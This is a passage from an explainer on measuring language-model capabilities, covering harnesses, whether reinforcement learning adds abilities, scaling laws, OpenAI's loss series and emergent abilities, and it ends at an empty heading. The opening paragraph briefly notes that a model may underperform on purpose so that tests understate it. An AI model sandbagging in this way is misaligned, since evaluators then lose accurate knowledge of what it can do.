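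Better tools can matter as much as better prompts. In Barnett and Thiergart's example, a harness raised a model's success rate more than tenfold. Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one of ARC Prize's two harnesses and 99.9% with the other. But elaborate tools do not always help. Adamczewski and Bloom let Astra delegate work to copies of itself and search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, although neither feature had improved results over a very simple harness on an earlier set of open conjectures. A model may also underperform on purpose, and then even a skilful, well-funded test will understate what it can do.

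Further training can move the bound a long way, but it also changes the model, so a success is harder to interpret. If a model solves a problem only after another month of training, the training may have brought out an existing ability or created a new one.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers have argued about this mostly in connection with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers use to train reasoning models. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. This raises scores considerably, but it might do so either by giving the model new abilities or by making it reliable at things the base model could already do occasionally.

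Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

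A made-up benchmark with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%, while the trained model solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 93% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who will ask once and needs the right answer, but the base model can solve more problems if someone can pick out the correct solution from a hundred attempts.

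Yue and colleagues found that, on a set of competition problems from 2024, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model solved. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that current RLVR models remain bounded by their base models. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the share of problems solved whether the model had few attempts or many.

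The usual training rule helps to explain why RLVR would have this limit. In GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, the model writes a group of solutions and each gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. The algorithm then strengthens or weakens each solution according to its advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every solution in the group is wrong, every $r_i$ equals $\bar{r}$, every advantage is zero, and the rewards teach the model nothing about that problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out. With groups of eight and a 2% chance per attempt, this happens 85% of the time.

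Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reject the measure. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they argue that a base model given enough attempts reaches many right answers through bad reasoning. They counted a right answer only if a second language model judged the reasoning correct too. When answers were counted this way, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

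If the judge accepts some faulty reasoning, the base model probably gains more, because it produces more of it, and the finding stands. But if the judge rejects sound reasoning because the base model sets it out untidily, the finding could be an artefact. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems that each model solved. They checked six competition problems for each model and found at least one sound solution to five of the base model's six and four of the trained model's six, though these are too few problems to settle much. Their programming results are harder to explain as guesswork, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

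Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning even though it checks only the answers. If sound reasoning gives the right answer with probability $\alpha$, unsound reasoning does so with a lower probability $\beta$, and a share $p_c$ of the solutions are sound, then in large groups the expected advantage of a sound solution approaches

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

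which is positive. This shows that RLVR can improve reasoning and does more than reward lucky answers. But the proof assumes a group with both right and wrong answers, and training can only strengthen sound solutions that the model already writes sometimes. It is therefore compatible with the view that RLVR makes existing abilities more reliable.

Wang and colleagues reply that a large enough gain in reliability amounts to a new ability. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, it gets all five right with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. At 70% per step, the probability rises to $0.7^5$, or about 17%. They trained models only on single operations in invented systems of algebra, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The models' success rates on the chains correlated with the product of their success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients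 between 0.69 and 0.96.

Their experiment is good evidence for the mechanism. Whether the result is a "new" ability depends on the success rate below which a model counts as lacking the ability. They treat a rate below about 2.3% as practically zero, because that is roughly the upper bound after 128 failures. But a model with a 2% success rate has an 87% chance of solving the problem in 100 attempts, and even a 0.24% rate gives about a 91% chance in 1,000 attempts. The base model needs a thousand attempts to do what the trained model can do in a few. People may agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the capability is new, which is a good reason to state the number of attempts.

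Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, investigated when RLVR extends a model's range. (This is a different Yue.) They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning on problems of this length raised the models' single-attempt scores on them but not their 128-attempt scores. When they applied it to slightly longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, the models improved even at 128 attempts, both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning also carried the skill over to a new kind of story problem when examples of it made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when there were almost none.

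On this account, ordinary RLVR shows little gain on familiar problems when the model gets many attempts, and no gain on problems so hard that the model never solves them. It extends what the model can solve on problems between these extremes. The models had only 100 million parameters and did only arithmetic, so the exact thresholds won't transfer to commercial models, but the pattern fits the GRPO formula well.

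Cai and colleagues used this idea on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to about twenty of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. The share of test problems that the models solved in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions may explain some of the gain, since distillation also extended the range of problems that models could solve in Yue and colleagues' experiments. But the result shows that a base model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it after a little more training.

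Results are mixed on tasks that require a model to combine skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target value. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with unfamiliar structures. *OMEGA* (2025) found large gains on separate mathematical skills but, in most settings, accuracy near zero on problems that called for a new strategy. Two studies of models' internals also reached different conclusions, though both could be right because they looked at different things. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed what models output but left their internal representations of arithmetic errors unchanged. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty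 in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that played no detectable part in reasoning early in training but did by the end.

The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* calls the debate unresolved and says the outcome depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. That seems the most reasonable reading. Most of the experiments also used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually beat the base model at every number of attempts.

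### The best score for a given amount of compute

If no single model's failure gives a good upper bound, perhaps thousands of models together do. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected the benchmark scores of about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. Many were different post-trained versions of the same base models, so the collection includes the efforts of a great many people to get good results from a given amount of pretraining. For each benchmark they drew a curve near the top of the cloud of scores:

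$$q(z) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1+e^{-(a+\beta z)}}.$$

Here $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of the pretraining compute, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The curve starts near $y_0$, rises with compute and levels off at $y_0+L$. The fitting method penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for passing below a score as for passing the same distance above it, so about 98% of the scores lie below the fitted curve. An ordinary fit would run through the middle of the scores.

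At $10^{24}$ operations, less than a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs by late 2025, the curve gives 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 54% on MATH Lvl 5 (difficult competition problems). Base models were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on the other two. Post-training therefore seems to add little to what a model knows, but much more to how well it follows instructions or solves mathematics problems.

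Zhang, Jin and colleagues fitted the curves to older models and checked them against newer ones. If a curve marked a stable boundary, about 2% of the newer models should have beaten it. On four of the six benchmarks, the actual share was within 2 points of that. The error averaged 2.2 points across all six, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, so knowing the compute helped modestly. On MATH Lvl 5, too many newer models beat the curve.

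The method puts about 2% of models above the curve by design, so the curve is not a true ceiling. It also reflects only the models that people have built and tested, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues say that the real boundary could be higher if some better training method is rare in their data. In a separate analysis by model size, they estimated that the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose over the period from 3% to 94% on MATH Lvl 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

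Part of that rise may come from extra pretraining, since a newer model of the same size may have been trained on much more data, and therefore with more compute. In a comparison by compute instead of size, the boundary on MATH Lvl 5 moved mainly at the high end. Even so, the early 3% was far below the most a model of that size could do. A developer can use the curves to estimate what score a given budget will probably achieve with current methods, but a regulator can't use them to rule out higher scores.

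### What a transformer cannot compute

Proofs can provide upper bounds that no amount of testing could. They start from the structure of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the tokens at the same time. This suits parallel hardware, but it limits how many steps the model can perform in sequence before it produces the next token. A model with 80 layers performs 80 rounds of computation, whether the input is a sentence or a book.

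William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They proved that if a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and the number of digits in its arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the input length, then in a single pass it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and gates that can output the majority value of their inputs, where the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length.

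Given five cups in a row and a long list of swaps, each between two cups, a child can work out where every cup ends up by making the swaps one at a time. But if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, this problem is outside the complexity class TC⁰, so no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it in one pass for lists of every length, however it is trained or prompted.

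A model can get past this limit if it can write down intermediate steps. It writes the new order of the cups after each swap, so the next pass only has to apply one more swap to that order. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps, under some technical assumptions. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can solve the cup problem for lists of any length. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for practical computation.

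The negative theorem covers every possible setting of the parameters, so it applies to every model of that kind that anyone will ever train. The positive theorem shows only that some setting would work. Training may not find that setting, so the theorem gives no lower bound for any actual model.

Even the negative theorem seldom answers a practical question, because it is about lists of unlimited length. A network could process a list of 1,024 swaps in ten rounds by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Each doubling of the list adds one round. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in later work that transformers can use this method, so a model with dozens of layers might in principle handle any list it is likely to be given. Most models today can also write out their steps, and many can run a program that carries out the swaps.

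The theorems also concern the worst case. For example, there is probably no efficient method that always finds the shortest route through a set of cities. If so, no transformer with a practical number of steps can always find it, and neither can any other computer. Delivery companies still plan good routes. Theorems can't answer most questions people have about a model, such as whether it can find the bugs in a company's software or do an accountant's job, because nobody can define those tasks precisely enough to prove anything about them.

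## Predicting a model's loss from its training compute

Developers can often predict a model's pretraining loss quite accurately before they train it. They train many smaller models, fit a curve to the losses and extend the curve to the size they plan to build. No theorem gives the exam score that a particular model will get. The claim that more compute gives a lower loss has better evidence behind it than any other step in the argument that larger data centres will lead to models that can do accountants' work.

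### Loss and perplexity

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the loss, the average of $-\ln p$ over the true next tokens, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that the model gave "really" a probability of 1/8, "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/4. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\text{loss} &= \tfrac{1}{3}\,(2.08+0.69+1.39) \approx 1.39\\ \text{perplexity} &= e^{1.39} \approx 4\end{aligned}$$

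Perplexity converts the average loss into a number of options. A model with a perplexity of 4 predicts as well, on average, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Many papers call the loss "cross-entropy" or "log-perplexity".

Loss avoids some of the problems with benchmarks. It needs no answer key, because the correct next token is already in the text. It also reflects small improvements. A model that raises the probability of the correct token from 1% to 2% gets a lower loss, even though it would still get the question wrong on a benchmark.

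### Fitting the curve

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as model size, text and compute increased, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about 11% if the developer divided it well between a larger model and more text. They recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model with about five times as many parameters on less than twice as much text.

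Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at Google's DeepMind laboratory, came to different advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It is above zero because most passages can continue in several sensible ways, so nobody could predict every token. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from having a finite model, and $B/D^{\beta}$ the extra loss from having finite text.

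Their fit gave $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94.$$

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, it gives

$$L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 \approx 1.81.$$

Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so the larger model would need a hundred times as much compute as Chinchilla. That increase halves the part of the loss above $E$, from about 0.25 to 0.12. A further hundredfold increase would halve it again, to about 0.06. Under this formula, more compute always lowers the loss, but each hundredfold increase lowers it by half as much as the one before.

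The formula also shows how much the loss depends on how compute is divided between model size and training data. DeepMind's earlier Gopher model took roughly as much compute as Chinchilla, but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, which is higher than its prediction for Chinchilla. Chinchilla did predict text better, although it was a quarter of the size.

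Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the older advice on the learning-rate schedule, which controls how fast the parameters change during training. Kaplan's team had not adjusted the schedule to the length of each run. Later researchers pointed to other details, such as how the team had counted compute. Whichever explanation is right, minor choices in small experiments led to advice that would waste a lot of money at full scale.

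### A mistake in the constants

Hoffmann and colleagues also made a mistake in fitting their formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues did not have the original data, so for *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) they recovered about 240 of the results from a chart in Hoffmann's paper. The published formula fitted these points badly, and its confidence intervals were far too narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. DeepMind's researchers traced the fault to a fitting program that had stopped too early.

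The corrected constants are $E=1.817$, $A=482$, $B=2085$, $\alpha=0.348$ and $\beta=0.366$. They make little difference at Chinchilla's size and more beyond it.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the parameters and text | No limit on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's constants | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.69 |
| Corrected constants | 1.97 | 1.89 | 1.82 |

The original formula predicts a loss of 1.81 for the larger model. The corrected formula, fitted to the same few hundred small models, implies that no amount of compute would bring the loss below 1.82. That floor is uncertain by a few hundredths, so 1.81 may still be attainable.

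The correction also settled an inconsistency. With compute fixed, a developer gets the lowest loss when a small percentage increase in parameters would help as much as the same percentage increase in text:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

With the corrected constants, both sides come to about 0.028 for Chinchilla, so its 20 tokens per parameter were close to ideal. With the original constants, they come to 0.028 and 0.046, which would mean Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text. The corrected formula agrees with the other methods DeepMind used to choose Chinchilla's size.

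### What has to stay the same

A developer that uses the same training method throughout can predict a large model's loss from much smaller models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes fitting a curve to the losses of models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after the main run began, and the prediction was very close. It measured the loss on code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data.

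The constants apply to one kind of text, one architecture and one way of training, so changing any of these changes the curve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated how much such changes matter by training small models with each year's published methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44. Extending a 2019 curve would therefore have badly overestimated the compute needed in 2025.

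These factors come from runs of $10^{19}$ operations, and Chinchilla used almost 60,000 times as much compute. Patel and Han think carefully selecting data may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. Other improvements help large models more. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a method that saves 10% of the compute at $10^{20}$ operations but makes training four times as efficient at $10^{25}$. A developer who tested this method only on small models might discard it.

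The forecast also assumes that there is enough text to train on. Ten times Chinchilla's data is 14 trillion tokens, and the formula treats every token as new. Patel and Han report that training for dozens of passes over a small, carefully filtered collection gives worse results than training on a larger collection of lower quality. They did not test whether text written by other models can make up the shortage. If it can't, $D$ will stop growing at the old rate, however much companies spend on hardware.

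Compute alone doesn't determine a model's loss, even when the curve is right. Companies often train a smaller model on far more text than the formula recommends, because a smaller model costs less to run. Patel and Han estimate that they do up to 100 times the recommended amount of training. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens would need the same training compute as Chinchilla, with 100 times as many tokens per parameter. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.03 for this model and 1.97 for Chinchilla, but the smaller model would cost about a tenth as much to run.

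### OpenAI's loss series

Companies rarely publish the losses of their best models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released the losses of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI measured them on a fixed snapshot of its own code that was not in the models' training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

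GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, with which OpenAI began to get major results in mathematics, had about 0.76. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the true next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. These losses are all far below the floor of 1.69 or 1.82 in DeepMind's formula, but they can't be compared with it because the formula describes a broad mixture of text, most of it much harder to predict than code.

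Pachocki wants the whole industry to adopt loss as a common measure. In his view, pretraining creates a model's abilities, often ones nobody foresaw, and later training and prompting only bring them out. If so, a measure of pretraining should track the main source of new capabilities. He associates particular losses with particular abilities, such as a loss of 0.99 with fluent conversation, but says nobody could have known these pairings in advance.

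Pachocki also argues that loss stays useful for longer than benchmarks do. GPT-2 would score near zero on most current tests, and GPT-4 had largely saturated the tests of GPT-2's time. Loss on a fixed text can still distinguish a weak model from a strong one years later, whether people or AI systems did the research. He therefore proposes that companies agree on a limit, measured partly by loss, and not exceed it until they can monitor and understand their models well enough.

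Loss has an advantage over training compute for this purpose because it would reflect gains from more efficient methods. A company that discovers such a method can build a stronger model without using more compute, so a limit on compute would miss the improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that loss is a good candidate for one of several measures and urges other companies to publish theirs.

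### A faster fall in 2026

Two days after the essay appeared, METR published an analysis of the series, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Cotra and her colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, whose date they estimated from the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left one internal OpenAI model out of the fit.

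Both rates should be treated with caution. The steeper line's annual rate is extrapolated from less than ten months of data on only some of the 13 models. That rate also can't continue for long. From a loss of 0.76, a fall of 0.156 a year would reach zero in about five years, which would require the model to predict every token of the code with certainty.

The slower line averages over an uneven period. A fall of 0.022 a year adds up to less than 0.1 between 2022 and early 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4 from March 2023, so the loss fell by at least 0.06 a year between them. Mowshowitz sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The series looks more like a drop, a long pause and another drop than like slow progress followed by fast progress.

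GPT-4.5, a much larger model from February 2025, was an exception to the pause. On Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, it had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, so OpenAI had reached that level a year before METR's breakpoint and then released models with a higher loss. A chart of the lowest loss reached by each date would show an earlier and more gradual change.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) gives possible reasons. Continuing the old trend would have required about $10^{27}$ operations and occupied at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips for months. The company needed those chips to serve users and run experiments, and post-training had become a cheaper way to improve its models. Epoch's researchers expected OpenAI to return to larger pretraining runs with GPT-6, once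 it had enough hardware.

This makes a catch-up the most natural explanation of the 2026 drop. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gives a detailed version of this explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its problems with pretraining, applied all that research together, and then used the computing capacity it had built up. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud and GPT-6.2, which would leave time for another large run, since outsiders think such runs take three or four months. gw considers this the hypothesis against which any other explanation should be judged, and criticizes METR for leaving it out of its post.

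Much of gw's account is guesswork from public remarks, as gw admits, but OpenAI's explanation is similar. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to the automation of its research. It says AI systems had already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

Future progress depends on how large that smaller part is. A company can use up two years of stored research only once, so progress should slow after a catch-up. Automation could keep the rate high or raise it further. The loss series alone can't separate these causes because it plots loss against date, not compute. Raschka wishes for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lay on the earlier models' curve, more compute would explain the drop. If they lay well below it, OpenAI must have improved its methods or its data.

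Even that chart would leave some doubt. As Davidson's example shows, a new method may improve results only in a large training run, and then the gain can't be meaningfully divided between the method and the compute. To show how much AI systems contributed, OpenAI would also have to say which improvements those systems designed.

### Whether the loss measures the same thing each time

Comparisons of loss assume that every model has the same task, and a change of tokenizer can break that assumption. Suppose a tokenizer splits a piece of code into 300 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 270. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 270 tokens, a model that gives the code the same probability has a loss of 1.00 per token, although it predicts the code equally well.

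Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has about twice as large a vocabulary, and larger vocabularies usually mean fewer and longer tokens. An uncorrected chart would thus make the later models look worse than they are and could hide some progress during the pause. It would not explain the drop in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again in the other direction. Researchers can avoid the problem by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes:

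$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L \times \text{number of tokens}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}.$$

This number doesn't depend on how the tokenizer divides the text.

According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out code. Chance is unlikely to explain the shape. Suppose that the test set had only 100,000 tokens and that the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of the average would be $2/\sqrt{100{,}000}$, or about 0.006, while the loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. The true error is larger because tokens in the same file resemble one another. But every model predicts the same files, so an unusually hard file raises all their losses and has little effect on the differences between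 them.

Loss on a small sample of one company's code could still be a poor guide to loss on other text. A developer can lower the loss on code by adding more code to the training data, and the model might then predict novels or medical notes no better than before. OpenAI concedes that loss on code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data, and suggests using general text to compare them with modern models. It chose code because that is the test its researchers rely on most today. The mix of training data may well have changed between 2022 and 2026 too, in which case part of the fall in loss reflects a closer match between the training data and the test.

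Patel and Han varied the training data in their experiments, so they decided that loss on a fixed text could not fairly compare their models. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, which made the results noisier. Their choice suggests that a series of losses is most informative when the developer changes little besides the model's size, which is rarely the case over four years.

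Comparisons between companies are harder still, because companies use different tokenizers and training data, but they are possible in practice. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*, a Japanese news report, says that Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. That result shows that the two models are about equally good at predicting OpenAI's code, but they could differ a good deal at everything else. If there were a binding limit, a company close to it would also want a high loss on the test instead of a low one, and could get it by training on less code of that kind. Mowshowitz thinks that comparisons between companies can wait, because the change in loss within one company's series matters most at first.

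### The unknown floor

Pachocki says that OpenAI does not know the floor for its test set, the equivalent of $E$ in Hoffmann's formula. Without it, nobody can say how large an improvement a given fall in loss represents. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removes about a quarter of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.3, and about half if it is 0.6.

With Hoffmann's original constants, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the avoidable loss. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether loss on OpenAI's code follows the same rule. If it does, the fall would correspond to about 7 times the compute with a floor of 0.3 and about 80 times with a floor of 0.6.

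Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly as it nears the floor, and each small reduction to bring a larger gain in intelligence. The formula implies the slowdown, but the larger gains are a conjecture. If the conjecture is right, loss is hard to use as a measure of progress, because a slower decline could mean either that progress is fading or that the models are near the floor and their abilities are improving as fast as ever.

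### Progress that the loss misses

OpenAI measures the loss on base models, which predict each token without reasoning first. Pachocki lists this as one weakness of his own proposal, because letting a model write out its reasoning greatly increases what it can do but leaves its loss unchanged. Better tools and reinforcement learning after pretraining have the same effect.

Models can become much more capable with little change in loss. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, yet its Pro version solved 31% of the original FrontierMath Tier 4 problems. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Someone who tracked only loss would have thought the company had stopped making progress. An agreed limit on loss would not have prevented any of that progress.

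## From loss to performance on particular tasks

Even a developer who could predict the next model's loss perfectly would not know which tasks it will solve, because the loss is an average over so many kinds of token. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and that a new model gives these tokens a probability of 99% where the old one gave them 10%. The old model was hopeless at arithmetic and the new one is nearly perfect, but the average loss falls by only

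$$0.001 \times (2.303 - 0.010) \approx 0.002.$$

Under the corrected version of DeepMind's formula, a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its training text would have a loss about 0.08 lower. That drop could include up to 35 improvements like the one in arithmetic, or it could come entirely from slightly better guesses about punctuation and common words.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

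*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and collected dozens of examples from published results. On a set of short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. The version with 13 billion parameters, trained with about $2\times10^{22}$ operations, did far better. On MMLU, models trained with about $10^{22}$ operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with between $3\times10^{23}$ and $5\times10^{23}$ scored well above chance. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have led to the prediction that the larger ones would fail too.

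Results on the Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, misled people in this way. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance when given one example. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault, and proposed training a different kind of model of about the same size. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times the compute and none of the major changes they had suggested.

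The size at which an ability appears can also change. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance but two older, larger models, with 137 and 175 billion, did not. They think better training data may be part of the reason. So a statement like "this ability emerges at $10^{23}$ operations" is true only of certain models trained in certain ways.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

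*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose the right answer to a question is ten tokens long, a model gets each token right independently with probability $p$, and the grader gives credit only if all ten are right. The model then earns credit with probability $p^{10}$.

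| Chance of getting each token right | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Answers exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

If $p$ rises smoothly as models grow, a chart of exactly right answers will be almost flat for a long time and then climb steeply. A short test makes the flat part look even flatter, because a model with a 0.1% success rate will usually get every question wrong on a 100-question test.

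Real tokens aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, but the GPT-3 models behaved much as the formula implies. They had the models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. The ability to produce four or five correct digits seemed to appear suddenly when they counted only exact answers, but the models improved smoothly with size when they counted how many tokens were wrong in the same outputs. They then wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest model gave more exact answers than chance would.

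Researchers have also created sudden jumps in measured performance on purpose by changing how a task is graded. Small networks that classify handwritten characters improve gradually with size, but they seem to gain the ability abruptly if they get credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks and the source of many claims of emergence. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full credit if the model ranks the right option first and none otherwise. The 92% figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use these rules, since widely used rules will account for many jumps whatever the cause.

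By this argument, steady progress can look like a leap, but the leap may still matter to people using the model. Someone who asks for a ten-digit account number needs all ten digits to be right. A model with $p=0.5$ is useless to them and one with $p=0.99$ is fairly reliable, so the exact-match score reflects how useful the model is to them. The score based on wrong tokens is better for forecasting. A developer who sees $p$ rise from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.8 has good reason to expect success soon, even though the exact-match rate has only reached 11%.

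Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete. On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers fell even while the models' scores stayed near chance. But the researchers could not tell from this at what size the scores would start to rise, or why models begin to get the intermediate steps of a problem right. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may have emergent abilities, and that their own work shows only that some of the claimed ones are mirages.

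### Jumps under smoother scores

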